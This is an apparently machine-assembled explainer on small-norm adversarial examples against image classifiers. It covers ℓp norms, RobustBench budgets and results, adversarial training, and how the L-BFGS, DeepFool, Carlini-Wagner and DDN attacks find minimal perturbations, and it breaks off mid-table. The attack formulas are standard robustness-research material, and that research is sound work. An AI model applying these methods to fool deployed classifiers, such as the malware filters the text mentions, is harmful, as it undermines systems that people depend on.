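# Small norm-bounded adversarial perturbations and attacks that drop the norm bound

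## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input designed by an attacker to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a panda that a model classifies as a gibbon with high confidence after a small, calculated change to the image. Interest in such inputs grew after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small to see could fool neural networks.

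Most research since then has limited the attacker to changes with a small norm, which is a mathematical measure of size, and many attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model. Other attacks drop the limit and recolour, deform or regenerate the image, which can alter what it shows or leave visible traces. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of attack reveals about a model.

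### Images as lists of numbers

An image classifier takes an image and picks one label from a fixed list. Research in this field often uses two collections of labelled images: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A grey pixel has one brightness value and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales it to between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the image as a vector x, which lists all of these values in a fixed order. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the CIFAR-10 size, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and one of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528. Each image is then a point in a space with that many dimensions, so the distance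 between two images can be measured.

The classifier is a function f that turns x into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually end with softmax, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. The decision boundary between the points a model labels "cat" and the points it labels "dog" consists of the points where the two scores tie. An attacker who changes x into an altered image x′ adds the perturbation δ = x′ − x, which has one number for each value in the image. The attack works if δ moves the image across a decision boundary into a wrong class.

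### A broad definition and a narrow one

Goodfellow and Papernot's definition covers any input that an attacker builds, by any method, to cause an error. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers this broad definition, though he acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one and that usage has shifted. He includes a photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag after looking for a strange setting that would fool a model. The model tagged it only as "material". The photo has no clean original and no perturbation. Goodfellow also includes inputs that fail to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

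An image classifier's output is wrong if it differs from the true label, which is the class that human judges assign. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write this standard as a function O, which returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage" answer if people would see no valid class. Broadly, x′ is an adversarial example if the model's answer on it differs from O(x′). In their experiments, they used a group of people in place of O and counted a label only if at least about 70% of them agreed on it. Goodfellow regards human labels as perhaps the best approximation to the truth, but still an approximation, because people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions.

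Asking people about every altered image is slow and expensive. Most papers therefore use a narrower definition, which Tramèr and colleagues also spell out. Take an image x that the model classifies correctly. An altered image x′ is adversarial if it meets two conditions:

- the model's answer on x′ differs from its answer on x;
- the size of x′ − x, under some chosen norm, is at most ε.

The number ε is the budget. Neither condition includes the true label of x′, so the definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label, or O(x′) = O(x). Evaluators rely on this assumption whenever they give the altered image the original's label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopts budgets from earlier literature on the understanding that the true label should stay the same within them. Experiments with people can test this assumption because it is a claim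 about human judgement.

Some attacks, such as hidden voice commands, would count as adversarial examples only under the broad definition. Hidden voice commands are recordings that speech-recognition software interprets as speech but people do not. Carlini and Wagner remark that, strictly speaking, these are not adversarial examples, because the recording does not resemble an original.

### Four norms

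For a perturbation with n values, the general formula for the ℓp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives two of the four norms in common use, and letting p grow without limit gives a third. The fourth, ℓ0, is a count:

- ℓ0: the number of values that changed, i.e. the number of positions where δᵢ ≠ 0
- ℓ1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs
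- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), ordinary Euclidean length
- ℓ∞: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|, the biggest single change

Carlini and Wagner build attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while *IWA* (2021), a paper on gradient-based attacks, uses ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. As *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes, ℓ0 is not strictly a norm. It counts the input values that changed, and doubling every change leaves that count the same, whereas a norm would double.

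Suppose an image has only four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and an attacker changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its ℓ2 length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A second attacker could reach the same ℓ2 length by moving all four pixels a little, and the other three norms would then come out differently:

| Norm | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
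|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The first perturbation is smaller than the second under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger under ℓ∞, so calling a perturbation "small" means little without specifying the norm.

Two differences in convention can confuse a reader comparing papers. For colour images, some researchers compute ℓ0 by counting changed values and others by counting changed pixels; Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Some papers keep pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale, where an ℓ∞ budget of 8 is the same as 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

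### What the usual budgets allow

Croce and colleagues' benchmark, RobustBench, fixes the budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range. There is no limit on how many values move. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

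(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74

For a 224 × 224 colour image with a limit of 4/255 on each value, the same calculation gives a maximum ℓ2 length of (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1. This is 3.5 times the previous maximum, even though the limit is half as large, because the image has 49 times as many values.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits a different set of changes, and neither set contains the other. A perturbation of this size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 0.009, a little over 2 steps out of 255. If the attacker changes only one value instead, that value can move by half its range, roughly sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget would allow.

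To compare models, researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, next to robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. These budgets remain standard. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 RobustBench models whose developers had trained them to resist attack:

| Images | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
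|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Bunzel describes 0.5 in ℓ2 as a weaker threat than 8/255 in ℓ∞. The higher robust accuracy in the second row fits that description, although the two rows average over different models. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, an undefended network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under attack, far below any of these averages. The top-ranked model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

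### Two search problems

An attacker who works with norms can ask for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, or for the most damaging one that a budget allows. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) sets out both as optimisation problems. For an image x with true label y they look like this:

| | Norm-minimising attack | Fixed-budget attack |
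|---|---|---|
| Objective | make ‖δ‖ₚ as small as possible | make the loss L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible |
| Constraint | the model's answer on x + δ is not y | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| Valid image | every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 | every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 |
| Result | a distance | success or failure at the budget ε |

The loss is a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the correct answer. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, instead use a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Their attack lowers the margin, which is equivalent to raising a loss, and the model's answer is wrong once the margin falls below zero.

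The solution to the norm-minimising problem is the distance from x to the nearest part of the decision boundary where the answer becomes wrong. An image that the model already misclassifies has distance zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses these distances to give robust accuracy at any budget ε, as the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. Take five test images with ℓ∞ distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Clean accuracy is 80%, since four of the distances are above zero. At a budget of 4/255, three distances are above the budget, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 8/255 it is 40%, and at 12/255 it is zero. A fixed-budget attack at 8/255 would have produced only the 40% figure.

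The ranking of models can depend on the perturbation budget, because one model may be more robust at small budgets and another at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from the RobustBench setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

All of this assumes that the attacker solves the problem exactly, which nobody can do in practice for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy for ℓp budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Attacks instead search step by step. A norm-minimising attack may return a perturbation larger than the smallest one that works, and a fixed-budget attack may miss a perturbation that would have succeeded. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound.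 For example, MeanSparse, the second-ranked model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of four attacks, but another attack lowered that to 73.10%.

### Access, goals and defences

An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and parameters. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a slight change in each value of the image. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and usually works by querying the model. Some see the scores for each class, and others see only the final label. Some attack a substitute model of their own, hoping that the result also fools the target. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box".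 Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" inconsistently and asks researchers to specify the access they assume.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, as in the table above. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular class t, so the constraint changes from "the answer is not y" to "the answer is t". Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building, who succeeds only if the system identifies them as someone with access.

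Most models on the leaderboards use adversarial training as their defence. Developers repeatedly attack the model during training and add the attacked images to the training data with their original labels. Goodfellow and Papernot describe perturbing a picture of a cat until the model classifies it as a vulture, then training the model to classify the perturbed picture as a cat. Training, like testing, therefore assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label.

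Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a budget changes the model's answer on a given image. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. According to Croce and colleagues, this bound is often far too low, particularly for models not trained with certification in mind. It can also be tight, as it is for one small five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The network's provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

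## The case for bounding perturbations by a small norm

Researchers settled on small-norm budgets between 2013 and 2017 and have since defended them in several ways. Some argue that a small budget makes attacks easy to score and compare, while other arguments concern what a failure reveals. Some of these arguments are much stronger at a budget of 1/255 than at 8/255.

### How the small-norm game became standard

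Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption shared by most people in computer vision. Because a tiny change to an image does not normally alter what it shows, a network that recognises objects well should give the same answer on near-identical copies. They used a targeted norm-minimising attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. They approximated this change by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, and tuned the weight by search. For every network and sample they tried, they found an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a whole set of different photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255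 brightness steps.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel made two small networks misclassify every image, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) moved from the smallest ℓ2 change to a fixed ℓ∞ bound, and justified the bound by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore not treat two inputs differently if every value differs by less than that.

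They also explained why such small changes could matter. Suppose a model computes a score w·x, with one weight for each of n values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however large the image is, but its effect grows with n. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score rises by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and by 5.9 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528.

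Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks were close enough to linear for the same approach to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits. Adversarial training cut this error rate to 17.9%.

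Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one formula:

min over θ of the average, over images (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, here all those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε for a fixed ε. The part in brackets is the highest loss the attacker can cause on each image with a perturbation from S. The developer picks the network's parameters θ to keep the average of these losses low.

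They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the attacker's side. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, and repeats. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Testing with the one-step method alone would have overstated its robustness, at 56.1%. Seven years later, Bartoldson and colleagues still used the same formula and budget.

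### Reusing the original label

If a perturbation is too small to change what the image shows, evaluators can reuse the original label without having anyone check the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as using "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

There is no obvious substitute for a small norm bound at the scale of current training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, using a ten-step attack to perturb the training images. Paying people to judge each perturbed image would be infeasible, and the attack produces new images as the model changes.

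How safe it is to copy the label depends on the budget. Below 1/255, the sensor precision argument applies and copying is very safe, because ordinary image storage discards differences that small. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the much larger MNIST budget of 0.25 differently, noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits after the change. That reasoning does not apply to colour photographs, where a quarter of the brightness range can hold a lot of detail.

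Copying the original image's label to the perturbed image must also fail if the bound is large enough. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same uniform grey, for which no label is right. The usual bound of 8/255, about 0.03, is well below that and well above the sensor's precision. Croce and colleagues inherited this bound as a convention rather than a calculated limit. Bartoldson and colleagues have since judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model to be invalid.

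### Comparing results and proving them

By the time Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which had only faced weak attacks. A fixed perturbation budget lets researchers test every defence against the same range of attacks. It also lets outsiders measure properties that developers did not report. Bunzel compared the RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and norm.

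*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and that "this model is robust" is either irrefutable or trivially false unless the claim specifies which attacks it covers. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, a single successful perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.4 refutes the claim. A successful perturbation with a small ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 3 does not refute it, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

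But a fair comparison needs more than a shared budget. Croce and colleagues also exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such models often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust. The leaderboard therefore compares only defences that its standard attacks can test, and their ranking may change at another budget.

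A precise set of allowed changes also makes proofs possible. In the simplest case, suppose the linear model above answers "cat" whenever its score is above zero, its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and an image's score is 0.6. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3.5, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most 3.5ε. At ε = 0.1 the largest possible drop is 0.35, which proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. At ε = 0.2 the drop can reach 0.7, so an attack exists as long as the pixel values can change by 0.2 in the required directions without leaving their valid range. Nobody can do the same calculation for "any change after which people would still see a cat", because there is no formula for that set.

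For deep networks the calculation is much harder. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that if the loss is low for every perturbation in S, then by definition no allowed attack succeeds. But their training method does not prove that the loss is low everywhere, because it relies on PGD finding perturbations close to the worst. To test this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They compared this to cryptography, where security proofs assume an attacker with limited computing time. Still, they acknowledged that a few isolated perturbations could be far more damaging and that PGD might never find them, so ruling them out requires certified robustness.

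### Locating the fault in the model

A model may misclassify a dark, blurred photograph of a dog taken from behind because the dog is hard to see, the training data contains few such pictures, or the label is debatable. None of these reasons explains why a model would get a clear photograph right and a near-identical copy wrong, so something must be wrong with the way the model responds to its input.

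The comparisons with random noise strengthen this argument by showing that the direction of a change matters, not its size. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested this in training. A network they trained on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, close to the 89.4% for a network with no such training. Random changes push the score up in some places and down in others, so their effects mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push it in the same direction.

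Like label reuse, this argument is strongest at the smallest budgets. The larger the change, the easier it is to argue that the picture really did become harder to read. The argument also shows that a fault exists but not what it is. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in rare "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected explanations based on extreme nonlinearity and instead attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Researchers are still proposing new explanations.

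### Three motives, and a recent measurement

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying robustness:

- to defend a system against people who will attack it, for example to get malware past a filter
- to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone attacks it
- to measure how far machine learning is from human abilities

They illustrate the motive for worst-case testing with a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who searches for failures may find one quickly, and if a strong attacker finds none, chance is unlikely to cause one. A small-norm test supports that conclusion only for disturbances within the norm bound, and fog or a tilted camera can change an image by far more than a bound of 8/255 allows.

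One reason to study adversarial perturbations is to compare models with people. Carlini and colleagues observe that models with better-than-human accuracy on ordinary images can drop to the level of random guessing under perturbations that would not fool "even the most uninformed human". This comparison does not require a real attacker, and a small norm bound suits it well, because the gap between model and human is clearer when a smaller change fools the model but not a person.

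Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure that gap directly. For each class, they consider all the inputs to which a network assigns the class with more than 90% probability, and call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio

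(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10.

| Images in one class | Participation ratio (of 3,072 for CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 |
| Inputs that an undefended network confidently accepts | about 3,060 |
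| Inputs that the most robust networks confidently accept | about 250 |

The set of images that an undefended network confidently classifies as cats extends in almost every direction of image space. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the set includes a vast number of images that no person would call cats. This is why Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between the network and people exponential. Most samples from the set look like pure noise. If the set fills nearly all of the space, a photograph of a dog must lie close to some part of it, and a small perturbation is enough to move the photograph into the set.

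They support this with a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid goes from having few dimensions to having all 3,072, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then still about 7, which is four times the maximum ℓ2 length of 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

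Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 had lower-dimensional sets, and random starting images lay further from those sets. In one of the most robust networks (71.07% robust accuracy), some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, although the search had started from noise.

This helps the case for the small-norm test. Scores on this narrow test tracked a much broader difference between networks and people, even though none of the developers had trained their networks to reduce the dimension of these sets. But a correlation across 18 networks cannot show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training might reduce both separately. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs from a dataset, while people would also recognise a cat in a drawing,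 or in any of those photographs with faint noise added.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The small-norm test can also be defended as a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make other changes as well as small-norm ones can fool the model on every image that a norm-bounded attacker can. A model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 can therefore score no higher against an attacker who may also rotate or recolour the image. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp limit "highly limited" and accept that passing the test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against those attacks too.

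The word "almost" is needed because the argument works only if the stronger attacker has all the weaker one's options, and some real attackers don't. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can make large changes that the small-norm attacker cannot, but can't adjust each pixel that a car's camera records and may know nothing about the model's gradients. The argument holds much better for someone who uploads an image file to a system they know well.

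Defenders of the small-norm model do not generally present it as a realistic picture of attackers. Mądry and colleagues come closest, writing of "a concrete security guarantee" and defining the set of allowed perturbations as a formal description of the attacker's power. But they also call robustness to such well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" and name better measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research. Croce and colleagues describe small-norm robustness as necessary but not sufficient, and value it partly for its uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, call the norm "only a crude approximation" of the similarity between images, but also a stepping stone to more realistic problems. Szegedy and colleagues were studying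 how networks generalise, not modelling an attacker.

The objection that real attackers are not so limited therefore damages the security argument and leaves the scientific ones mostly intact.

### A field without a formal limit

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that research on attacking and defending language models, which has largely given up limits on perturbation size, is in a worse position because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

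A computer can check whether a small-norm attack on an image classifier has succeeded. With language models, success often means that the output is "harmful", a word with no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge, and it may be wrong. Automated searches reliably find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people do, but people working by hand still find some of the strongest attacks on language models, so evaluators of these models have no standard way to approximate the worst case. Attacks on language models also usually have no limit on the input, so developers have no defined set of inputs over which to prove that a model is robust.

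This shows the value of a formal limit, but not how much of the trouble comes from losing it. Language models differ from image classifiers in many other ways. Text comes in discrete units, which makes gradients less useful. The models have no single task with a correct answer, and companies change them without notice. An attacker who drops the norm bound on an image classifier still has continuous pixel values, usable gradients and a fixed list of classes. The evaluator mainly loses the label that the bound supplied automatically. Rando and colleagues explain that the norm served as a stand-in for "still the same picture", which researchers needed because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack.

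They also set out an opposing view, that work on language models looks messier because researchers are finally dealing with real security problems. They reply that a paper demonstrating a serious, immediate danger can be useful even if it defines the problem loosely. But work that aims at scientific understanding, they say, should choose narrow, formal problems, as the small-norm researchers did, because a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving broader ones. Results on CIFAR-10 give this advice mixed support. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024, and researchers could measure that gain only because the problem stayed the same. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

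## How norm-minimising attacks find the smallest perturbation

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact point nearest to an image at which the model's answer becomes wrong. No such formula exists for a neural network, so researchers have spent more than a decade improving approximations. Several of their attacks use the linear formula.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

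Take a classifier with two inputs and the score w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) and b = 0. It answers "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. The input x = (1, 0.5) has a score of 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so an attacker has to lower the score by 5 to reach the decision boundary. Any further step in the same direction, however small, changes the answer. Ignoring the limits on pixel values for now, these are the smallest perturbations that reach the boundary:

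| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 3 × 5/7 + 4 × 5/7 = 5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 4 × 1.25 = 5 |

The ℓ1 norm measures the total amount of change, so the attacker does best to put the whole change into the second value, where each unit lowers the score by 4 instead of 3. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. Once one value has moved by 5/7, moving the other just as far adds nothing to the norm, so the attacker moves both. The ℓ2 norm squares each change, so one large change increases the norm more than two moderate ones, and the best split is in proportion to the weights, 3 to 4.

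The same thing happens with thousands of pixels. ℓ1 attacks tend to change a few values a lot, and ℓ∞ attacks change nearly every value by the same amount. ℓ2 attacks spread the change widely but put more of it where the model is more sensitive.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use a general formula for these distances:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

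For ℓ2, q is also 2, so the formula divides the score by the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 5. For ℓ∞, it divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 7. For ℓ1, it divides by the largest absolute value, which is 4.

All three perturbations in the table are invalid because they push the second value below 0, the minimum pixel value. Among valid inputs, this classifier's score reaches zero only at (0, 0), so the smallest valid perturbation is (−1, −0.5) under all three norms. The pixel limits raise the smallest ℓ2 distance from 1 to about 1.12.

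### From L-BFGS to the Carlini-Wagner attack

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and there is a separate boundary for each wrong class. The requirement that the answer be wrong is also awkward for an optimiser, because an image either meets it or doesn't, which gives the search no direction to follow. The weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues used avoids this problem by turning the requirement into a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, their attack minimises

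c‖δ‖₂² + loss_t(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

where loss_t is the cross-entropy for the target label t. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients, in a version that keeps each variable within fixed limits. If the constant c is too large, the attack returns a tiny perturbation that does not fool the model. If c is too small, the perturbation works but is larger than necessary. The attack has to solve the whole problem again for each value of c it tries, which makes it slow.

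DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, has no constant to tune. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, finds the nearest decision boundary under that approximation, and moves there. Because the network is not linear, the attack repeats these steps until the predicted class changes. Carlini and Wagner describe DeepFool as efficient and note that it finds closer adversarial examples than the L-BFGS attack.

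But DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well beyond the boundary. Suppose a model has one input z and classifies it by the sign of the score 4 − z², and the attack starts at z = 1. The boundary is at z = 2, so the true distance is 1. At the start the score is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 3/2 = 1.5 away, at z = 2.5. The model misclassifies that point, so DeepFool stops there and returns a distance of 1.5, 50% too large.

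Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty and improved each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(the highest Zᵢ(x′) among classes i ≠ t, minus Z_t(x′), −κ)

The Z values are the network's logits, its scores before softmax. With κ set to 0, g falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and after that the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ makes the model misclassify with more confidence.

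They had compared seven versions of g. The best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which had been the usual choice until then. A trained network usually gives its answer on a clean image a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero. The gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is roughly 500,000 times larger. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the perturbation's size then has almost no influence on the attack. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single constant can work for the whole search when g uses logits.

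To keep pixel values within their limits, Carlini and Wagner wrote each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, so the optimiser can search over v freely. A binary search finds the smallest c that still produces a wrong answer. In one test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger.

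Some of the attack's changes were so small that rounding each pixel to a whole brightness step could undo them. The attack therefore repairs the rounded image by adjusting one pixel value at a time. In an extreme case, it fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Other norms needed different methods. The ℓ∞ norm is hard to minimise with gradients because, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, it penalises only the largest change. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold until it finds no solution. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixels that matter least to the result, and repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails on the remaining pixels.

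### Decoupled direction and norm

The best constant differs greatly between images. When Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST for *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and models with adversarial training often needed higher values. Their own attack, DDN, removes the constant. The objective is still to minimise ‖δ‖₂ while making the model's answer wrong, but the gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and a yes-or-no test sets its length ε. Each step goes as follows:

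1. Move δ a distance s in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + s·∇L/‖∇L‖₂.
2. If the current image already fools the model, shrink the length: ε ← (1 − γ)ε. Otherwise lengthen it: ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that length, x′ = x + ε·δ/‖δ‖₂, and clip any pixel outside the valid range.

Near the boundary, the length alternately grows and shrinks. With γ = 0.05, one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it drifts slowly inwards. Rony and colleagues chose this γ so that an attack of 100 steps, starting from a length of 1, could shrink the length to about 0.006, which is small enough to find a perturbation that changes one pixel by a single brightness level.

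The attack was much faster than Carlini and Wagner's. These are the results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each collection:

| Images | Carlini-Wagner: mean ℓ2 size | Time | DDN, 100 steps: mean ℓ2 size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
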